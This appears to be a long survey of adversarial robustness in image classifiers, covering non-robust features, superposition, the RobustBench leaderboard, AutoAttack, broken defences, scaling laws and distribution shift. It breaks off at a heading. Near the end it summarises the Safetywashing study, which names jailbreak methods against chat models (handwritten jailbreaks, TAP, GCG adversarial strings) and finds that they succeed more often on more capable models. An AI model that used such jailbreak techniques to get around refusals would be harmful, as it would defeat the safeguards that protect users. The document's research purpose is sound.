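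| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | Correct labels after retraining | Shifted labels after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Examples from the new attack almost never transferred, and a network trained on them learned only the visible objects. These examples exploit flaws in one particular network, so we can't learn anything about the data from them. With PGD, the retrained network still scored well above 0% on the correct labels, but it followed the visible object more often than the tiny changes, whereas the network in the original experiment followed the tiny changes more often. Which kind of pattern dominates seems to depend on the attack and the training settings.

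Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data have no brittle patterns to learn. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including the mislabeled ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

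Engstrom and colleagues accepted these examples and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that fixing bugs will not be enough while standard models also rely on such features. They added that the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. Their reply seems right, but it makes robust accuracy harder to interpret. Two networks can have the same low score, one because it relies on brittle but predictive patterns and the other because it has fitted mislabelled images. Checking whether the attacks transfer would help tell them apart. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates attacks on non-robust features from what it calls adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in a particular set of weights.

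### Useful to whom?

Features that pass every test on CIFAR-10 might still not be worth keeping. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, called for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. An artefact is a pattern produced by the instrument rather than by the thing observed, such as lens flare in a photograph. The riddle of induction is the philosophical problem of deciding which of the many patterns that fit past observations to trust in new cases.

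The answer matters most where scientists use networks to find patterns people can't see, such as in protein folding or the search for exoplanets. A non-robust feature there could be a discovery or an artefact, and accuracy on data from the same instrument may not distinguish the two. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) raises the same problem for medicine. If such a feature reflects a real regularity, a model that discards it to become robust performs its task less well. Ilyas and colleagues made a related point when they called adversarial examples a human phenomenon, since people decide which changes count as small.

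Non-robust features may also be closer to the features people use than the relabelling experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

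### Too many features in too little space

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the cause in how networks store features. A network represents a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the storage of more features than that in directions that overlap slightly. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length 1, then what the network reads for feature $j$ is

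$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one image. Suppose feature $j$ has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others. If a natural image fully activates three of them, the reading is off by 0.3. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.1 shifts the reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as fully activating feature $j$ would.

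Gorton and Lewis tested this in small models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability broadly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the models they compared, average interference was about twice as high without that training. Their evidence for ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, was only indirect. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, worked better on adversarially trained versions, which suggests less superposition. They could not change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changed as a result.

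They suggested that the result with wrong labels occurs because an attack activates a combination of useful features that interfere with the target class, and a new network can learn from this combination. That would require different networks to have similar patterns of interference. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that different networks can have such similar patterns. On an artificial task, correlations in the training data determined how networks arranged their features. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement. When networks had as many dimensions as classes, there was no superposition and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

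The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues made CIFAR-10 networks pass everything through a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the structure of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79. They concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the formula for such attacks does not establish superposition as their source. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which first proposed the link, declined to speculate about how much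 it matters in practice.

If superposition does matter, robust accuracy partly measures how much a network's features overlap. The same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. Robustness would still measure a different property from accuracy, since interference between features does little harm on natural images. But we might not be able to improve the two independently. Gorton and Lewis pointed out that superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, so reducing it would mean giving up capacity.

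### Do robust models learn more useful features?

A measure of progress should ideally predict something people want, such as how well a network trained on a large dataset can be adapted to a new task. Adapting a network this way is called transfer learning, which is unrelated to the transfer of adversarial examples between models. More accurate ImageNet models usually adapt better, so one might expect adversarially trained models, which are less accurate, to adapt worse.

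Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite on most of 12 image classification tasks in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They adapted each network in two ways: training only a linear classifier on the frozen network's features, and retraining the whole network.

| New task | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Retrained, standard | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
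| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

Across all 12 tasks, the robust networks scored an average of about five points higher with frozen features and less than one point higher after full retraining. They were also better starting points for systems that locate objects in a picture.

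Salman and colleagues proposed that accuracy and robustness have separate effects on transfer. One network design had an ImageNet accuracy of 73.7% after ordinary training and 56.8% after adversarial training. Yet when both versions were adapted to CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained one scored 97.3% and the standard one 96.1%. Accuracy still mattered among equally robust networks. Across designs trained with the same large perturbation budget, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 results. Someone choosing a network to adapt would therefore do better to consider both measures, as one would hope if robustness adds information beyond accuracy.

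But more robustness was not always better. The best training budget was a Euclidean length of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other tasks. CIFAR images are tiny, so even when enlarged for an ImageNet network they have no fine detail for a robust network to miss. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other tasks' images to the same size and enlarged them again, the results resembled those for CIFAR. The largest gains in the table may therefore be evidence about coarse images more than about features in general.

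Style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, is a smaller example of the same kind. It works poorly with a standard ResNet but well with a robust ResNet or with VGG, an older and less accurate network. Engstrom and colleagues found that VGG's early layers, which style transfer mostly relies on, are almost as robust as the robust ResNet's.

A concurrent study by Utrera and co-authors reached similar conclusions about transfer learning. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) partly supports these conclusions. It found that a model's robustness on ImageNet is a good predictor of its robustness on new tasks, though not necessarily of its accuracy on them.

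*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) instead attributes the advantage to regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Adversarial training both regularises a network and makes it robust. Salman and colleagues used it to train all their robust networks, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects. If regularisation explains the advantage, a network could adapt to new tasks just as well without being robust, and a higher robustness score achieved in some other way might not help it adapt.

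## The CIFAR-10 robustness leaderboard since 2018

Robustness can measure progress only if a score from 2018 means the same as one from 2024. The scores researchers report for their own defences are not comparable in this way, because they depend on how hard the researchers tried to break those defences. RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust classifiers, instead tests every model with the same attacks. Its CIFAR-10 list for a perturbation budget of 8/255 has 98 robust models and is a good place to see whether robustness measures progress.

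### Defences that other people broke

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) described how he and three colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defences they attacked. An earlier study had found that most defences from a 2018 conference only made the attack's search harder, and the thirteen failed in the same way. Ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, but those attacks were too weak. Carlini attributed this partly to incentives, since someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

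Four years later, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) counted more than 30 published defences that had been broken. The latest was Sabre, which a leading security conference had accepted. Its designers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%, according to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

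Two results in the Sabre paper should have raised doubts. It reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack, although robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. It also reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits with an attack budget of half the brightness range, at which no classifier can beat the 10% expected from guessing. Carlini changed one line of code and the accuracy fell to 0%. The designers revised the defence twice, and a one-line change broke each revision.

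Mistakes can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that appeared to reduce one defence's robust accuracy to almost zero. The attack's code allowed changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the budget. When the attack stayed within the budget, the defence was still meaningfully robust.

### How AutoAttack scores a model

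RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks one after another. Each works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to change successfully:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss
2. the same search with a different loss
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries out changes to square patches of the image

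The different loss in the second attack deals with a common way for defences to look robust by accident. A network can multiply all its class scores by 1,000 without changing any answer. Its confidence then rounds to 100%, the usual loss becomes flat, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein therefore used a ratio of differences between scores:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

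Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, while $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 5 and 1, the fraction is (9 − 5) / (9 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at 0.5.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model withstands all four attacks. The settings are the same for every model, so nobody can get a flattering score by tuning the attack badly. The score is still only an upper bound on true robustness, so Croce and colleagues excluded three kinds of defence that often stop standard attacks without making a model much more robust. These defences have zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for every image. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that excluding them may bias the leaderboard. They also list any lower score that an adaptive attack achieves.

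It is a warning sign when Square Attack succeeds where gradient-based attacks failed, because the gradient-based attacks have more information and should do better. This happened with k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defence. Its robust accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.4% after a longer search, mainly with Square Attack. Three other defences near the bottom of the leaderboard, from 2019 and 2020, have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies below 0.3%, hardly better than the listed standard model's 94.78% and 0%.

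### From 44% to 74%

The table shows some of the main steps on the RobustBench leaderboard. Each robust accuracy is the lowest that any attack has achieved against that network. All the networks are WideResNets, a common design that comes in different depths and widths.

| Year | Main change | Layers, width | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 34, 10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
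| 2019 | TRADES | 34, 10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 28, 10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 70, 16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images, no extra photographs | 70, 16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from better generators | 70, 16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images, deeper network | 94, 16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

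Leaderboard entries often differ in several ways at once, but some allow closer comparisons. One 2020 paper reports results for its largest network, which has 70 layers, trained with and without extra photographs. The extra photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%, almost nine points. When both were trained with the extra photographs, the 70-layer network scored only about three points higher than a 28-layer one.

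From 2021, researchers found that images from generators trained on CIFAR-10 could replace extra photographs as training data. The quality of these images appears to matter more than their number. Between 2021 and 2023, robust accuracy for the 70-layer network rose by 4.6 points while the number of generated images halved, although other details of training may have differed too. New loss functions and network designs have added less in recent years. In two comparisons with the same number of generated images, a new loss and a modified design each added about 0.4 points.

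More data and larger models, which drove much of this progress, also tend to raise clean accuracy. The most robust model's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' model. But without adversarial training, they don't produce comparable robustness, and even with it, clean accuracy predicts robust accuracy poorly. Three models on the leaderboard have clean accuracies between 93.6% and 93.8% but robust accuracies of 0.3%, 63.9% and 73.7%.

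Lower down the list, a model published in 2022 has 87.3% clean accuracy, almost the same as the model of Mądry and colleagues, but its robust accuracy is 62.8% rather than 44.0%. In this range, robustness at least could be improved separately, since it rose by almost 19 points while clean accuracy barely changed.

### The 75% record that did not hold

The highest AutoAttack score on the list, 75.28%, overstates the model's robustness. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation that developers can add to a network after adversarial training, and adding it to the 73.71% model produced this score. The operation suppresses small deviations of a feature from its average, which is meant to remove the effect of small adversarial changes while keeping most useful information.

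Suppressing small deviations also makes the network's response flat near the average, so a gradient-based attack gets little guidance there. An adaptive attack can use a smooth approximation of the operation when it computes gradients. This lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the addition. The same thing happened in two other cases, and with a different addition from 2021:

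| Addition | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, 2024 record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, model for CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE, 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

None of the apparent gains from the additions survived. The additions did not necessarily do harm, since attackers may have searched harder for weak points in them than in the original models. AutoAttack is reliable enough to distinguish 44% robust accuracy from 74%, but a lead of one or two points at the top can come from a defence that makes adversarial examples harder for it to find.

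The record of 73.71% was set in 2024, and no model on the leaderboard had beaten it by April 2026. Researchers still use the same test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports 50.45% for a small network with fast adversarial training, which saves time by using an attack that needs less computation. A fast method from 2020 had reached 43.2% with a similar network. Fast training has thus overtaken the result of Mądry and colleagues.

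### How far more compute can go

Adversarial training is expensive. With the usual ten attack steps, each training step costs about nine times as much as in ordinary training. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much robustness additional compute buys. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying network size, loss function, number of attack steps and the use of a million generated images. They then fitted a curve to the best robust accuracy at each level of compute $C$:

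$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86\times C^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, so a model at 60% would reach 61.4%. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that adding compute improves adversarial training far less than standard training, though they relied on earlier studies for standard training instead of running a matching experiment.

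The formula poorly predicts what researchers can achieve when they change the data as well as the compute. By this formula, going from 60% to 73.7% would take almost a billion times more compute. The 2024 record model took over $10^{21}$ operations, which by a rough calculation is only about 30 times as many as the largest runs of Debenedetti and colleagues, but it trained on far more generated images, and better ones. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that generated data was among the strongest predictors of robust accuracy.

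They also tried to reproduce a published result of 63.58% and got only 59.92% with what they believed was the same recipe. That difference is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, so small details of training can matter a great deal.

The record model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which took data into account. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. One of their formulas for the loss under attack, in the case of perfect generated images, is

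$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Worse generated images raise both $B$ and $E$, so a larger quantity cannot fully make up for poor quality.

The formula helped in deciding how to use a given amount of compute. It suggested that the previous record model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. The smaller network's robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

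Bartoldson and colleagues' long-range forecast was much less encouraging. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting close to the human level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or around 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The exact figure deserves little confidence because it is hundreds of millions of times more compute than any of their models used, and they acknowledged that a better training method could change it greatly. The prediction that scores will level off below 100% has independent support, though, because people also misclassify some of the attacked images.

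### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Under AutoAttack, the record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team tried to classify the attacked versions of these images and gave the original label for about 64% of them on average. Each did much better on the unaltered versions. If they also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling the scaling formula predicts.

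Some of the raters' errors were ordinary mistakes on small, blurry pictures. To separate these from images that the attack had really changed, Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label or one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. The often-quoted figure of 10% comes from the average human error rate. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the model because, for example, the attack had made a horse look like another animal.

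This contradicts the assumption that a budget of 8/255 leaves the correct label unchanged. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 54/255 apart, but an attacked image of a horse can look like a deer without being close to any deer photograph in the dataset.

Removing the invalid images raises the scores of both the model and people:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
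|---|---|---|
| Record model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The model is therefore closer to a perfect score than the leaderboard suggests, but the gap between the model and people is about 17 points either way.

Invalid labels cause a more serious problem near the top of the scale. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a deer to everyone, a model still earns a point for answering "horse" and none for answering "deer". A model could then score above the human level only by disagreeing with people about what the image shows. A higher score may well mean progress towards human ability, as the 2019 argument assumed, but only up to the human level.

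The distortion may also grow as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on standard ones. If so, each model has a different ceiling, and a larger share of highly robust models' failures comes from images that no longer match their original labels. Removing the same 727 images from every model's evaluation would not fully solve this, because attacks on different models produce different images.

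The human figures are rough, and 90% is an estimate rather than a measurement of human robust accuracy. All three people belonged to the research team, and the estimate assumes that they would make no mistakes on the images the model got right. They also faced attacks designed to fool a network, while the network faced attacks designed specifically against it. Attacks that targeted people directly might well lower their score, so the comparison favours people.

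### The price in clean accuracy

RobustBench shows how accurate each robust model is on clean images, but not how accurate it could have been without adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from four of its leaderboards with standard models. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average gap depended on the comparison:

| Compared with | Robust models included | Average gap in clean accuracy |
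|---|---|---|
| Best standard model (99.5%) | 98 | 12.0 points |
| Best standard model (99.5%) | 10 most robust | 5.9 points |
| Standard model of the same or a similar design | 96 | 7.6 points |
| Standard model of exactly the same design | 41 | 7.9 points |

The first comparison matters to someone choosing a classifier from all available models. It is a poor measure of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best standard models also differ in design and often in training data. Some were pretrained on hundreds of millions of other photographs. Comparing models of the same design removes about a third of the gap.

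Even for an exact match, the standard accuracy can differ between sources. Bunzel took standard accuracies from published papers and code projects rather than training new models. For the WideResNet with 28 layers and width 10, Bunzel used a published figure of 96.0%, but the standard model of the same design on RobustBench has 94.78%. The largest networks, including the 2024 record model, have no exact match because nobody has published their accuracy after standard training.

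A robust model's apparent loss of accuracy can depend heavily on the baseline. The record model's clean accuracy of 93.68% is 5.8 points below the best standard model but only 1.1 points below the standard model on RobustBench. The smaller figure understates the loss, because the record model learned from 300 million generated images and the standard model presumably did not. A fair baseline would have the same design and the same data. Raghunathan and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with half a million unlabelled images, where the gap was 4.6 points for ordinary adversarial training.

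A few models have almost eliminated the gap by combining two networks, one robust and one standard. The most accurate of them on CIFAR-10 reaches 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is higher than the RobustBench standard model's, but its robust accuracy is several points below the record.

Robust models lose more accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, Bunzel found that they were on average 14.0 points less accurate than standard models of exactly the same design. On ImageNet the gap was 8.5 points, even though the allowed perturbation is only half as large. Across all four leaderboards, 184 robust models had a matching or similar standard model available for comparison, and only two were more accurate than their standard counterparts, each by 0.4 points. Researchers have thus rarely achieved robustness without losing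 accuracy, although these results cannot show that the loss is unavoidable.

Whether the gap has narrowed also depends on the starting year. Robust CIFAR-10 models trailed the best standard model of the time by an average of 14.9 points in 2020, 6.3 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024. The 2023 average covers just four models, all trained with at least 10 million generated images, while some of the 2024 models were trained without any. In 2018, the only robust model was Mądry and colleagues' model, and the gap was 6.4 points because the best standard model in the comparison was only 93.6% accurate. The 2024 record model is 5.8 points behind the best standard model. Robust and standard models have both become much more accurate since 2018.

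The best accuracy of standard models on CIFAR-10 reached 99.4% in 2019 and 99.5% in 2020, and Bunzel lists no increase after that. Over the following four years, the best robust accuracy rose from about 66% to 74%. Robust accuracy could therefore still measure progress on this dataset after clean accuracy had come too close to 100% to measure much progress of any kind.

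## Naturally hard images and computed attacks

RobustBench measures resistance to changes that an attack computes for a specific model. Researchers also call a classifier robust if it copes with distribution shift, such as photographs from a new source, or with examples selected because they are hard. A model's accuracy on the original photographs is usually a good predictor of its accuracy on new ones, but not of its accuracy under attack.

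### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on new photographs, corrupted images and attacks. They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose model A scores 80% on the original test images and 75% on a new set, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the new images, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with five for A.

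They therefore defined effective robustness as accuracy on the new images beyond what accuracy on the original ones predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ predicts a standard model's shifted accuracy from its original accuracy, using a line fitted to 78 standard models. If standard models with 80% original accuracy typically score 69% on the new images, and those with 90% typically score 83%, then A has an effective robustness of +6 points and B of −7.

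Subtracting a baseline like this removes most of the correlation with accuracy from any measure of robustness, so the important result is how much variation is left. On ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating the steps used for ImageNet, the line explained practically all the variation between standard models. Among the more accurate models, one trained on 11,000 classes of image was 2.1 points above the line, and one trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. Training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

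Resistance to attack did not help on ImageNetV2 either. Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness under PGD had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Adversarial training did help with video. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the frame it handled worst among neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. This score resembles robust accuracy, which also depends on the worst of many similar images. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line on two collections of video. But adversarial training had also made the models less accurate in general, and on the worst frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on average than the version trained without it.

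The larger and newer set of 326 models that Hesse and colleagues compared also separates the two kinds of robustness. They measured robustness to new domains on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual pictures, as a share of clean accuracy. It had no statistically significant correlation with adversarial robustness, and some changes in training moved the two in opposite directions:

| Change in training | Adversarial robustness | Robustness to new domains |
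|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12% → 52% | 60% → 63% |
| Longer training with an improved recipe | 12% → 47% | 52% → 31% |
| Pre-training without labels, then fine-tuning | 16% → 24% | 58% → 73% |
| Training on images with captions | 18% → 10% | 56% → 100% |

The three-point gain in the first row could be due to chance, and the evidence for the drop in adversarial robustness in the last row is statistically weak. The training data for models that learn from captions probably also included many sketches from the web, though Hesse and colleagues found that these models still did better than others with similarly large training sets.

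### Why new photographs follow a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They converted both accuracies to a scale of standard deviations, using the function $\Phi^{-1}$ from the half-space formula, because percentages bunch up near 100%. A straight line then explained 99.7% of the variation on a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test set, 99.6% on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

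A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Each class is a cloud of points with noise $\sigma$ in every direction, and the two clouds have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier has weights $\theta$, scaled to length 1, and its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, then moves the centres a distance $b$ in opposite directions along a line $\Delta$. This gives

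$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)+\frac{b}{\gamma\sigma}\,(\theta\cdot\Delta)$$

The first term on the right is the same straight line for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If that direction is independent of the classifiers, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so all the classifiers lie close to the line when $d$ is large.

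An attacker does choose the direction with the classifier in mind. Miller and colleagues pointed out that the relation can then be far from a line, so that models with similar accuracy differ widely under attack. The usual budget shows this clearly. An attack with budget ε lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ of a linear classifier's accuracy by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\theta_i|$$

For a weight vector of length 1, the sum is 1 if the classifier uses a single feature and $\sqrt{d}$ if it uses all $d$ features equally.

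A simple example, much like the data of Tsipras and colleagues, has one strong feature with an average of 2 and 10,000 weak features with averages of 0.02, all with noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature and one that averages the weak ones both have a clean accuracy of 97.7%. An attack that moves every feature by 0.03 lowers the first to 97.6% and the second to 15.9%. A shift of the same Euclidean length in a random direction would typically change either accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so it would not reveal the gap of more than 80 points that the attack produces.

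The linear relationship can fail even without an attacker. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. This fits the earlier finding that errors in noise and errors on clean images can move in opposite directions. When the noise varied across pixels in the same pattern as the images, the figure rose to 93%. There was no linear relationship for tissue samples from a new hospital, where models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

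### Newer doubts about the line

These lines may look neat partly because they average over very different images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that searches a shifted test set for images on which the trend breaks down. They found coherent groups of images where models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse. They reported that in some benchmarks, such images made up more than half of the shifted test set.

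A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on pasture and camels on desert sand, from which a model could learn that any animal on green grass is a cow. This shortcut raises accuracy on similar photographs but lowers it on photographs of camels in meadows. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on the original data in many popular benchmarks because they contain no shifts that make such shortcuts harmful. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that, for linear classifiers, wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse this trend.

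A method that searches for exceptions will find some by chance, so the existence of these groups alone would prove little. Their size and coherence are better evidence. The groups do not contradict the simple model, which predicts a line only if the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. The line still holds for the test sets as a whole, and across them accuracy on new photographs adds little to clean accuracy as a measure of progress, but clean accuracy is a less reliable guide to accuracy on any particular kind of new photograph.

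### One score for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the most direct test of whether robustness is *uncorrelated across models*. They were worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, and asked which safety benchmarks would allow this. For language models, which have no single accuracy, they built a capability score:

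1. Test 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical exam questions.
2. Rescale the results on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the weighting of the benchmarks that spreads the models' totals out the most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component.
4. Use each model's weighted total as its capability score.

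In symbols, with $B_{ij}$ for the rescaled result of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ for the weights,

$$\text{capability score}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

If all the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score √12, or about 3.5. The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet instead.

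They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that one ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.979 |
| PGD at 8/255 | Changes computed from the model's own gradients | −0.418 |
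| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| Human jailbreaks | Handwritten prompts that try to get around refusals | −0.314 |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts written by another language model | −0.428 |
| GCG | Harmful requests followed by a computed string of text | −0.284 |

The paper gives the same figures as percentages, such as 97.9% for ImageNet-A. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of 0.815, the same as the figure for ANLI. On the three jailbreak tests, a higher score means that more attacks failed, so the negative correlations mean that attacks tended to succeed more often against more capable models.

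Ren and colleagues concluded that fixed collections of hard examples mostly track capability, while jailbreaks and gradient-based attacks measure something distinct. They suggested that static tests may be easier to use for safetywashing than dynamic ones. If their conclusion is right, Carlini and colleagues' 2019 claim holds for attacks but not for hard examples.

### Hard for one network only

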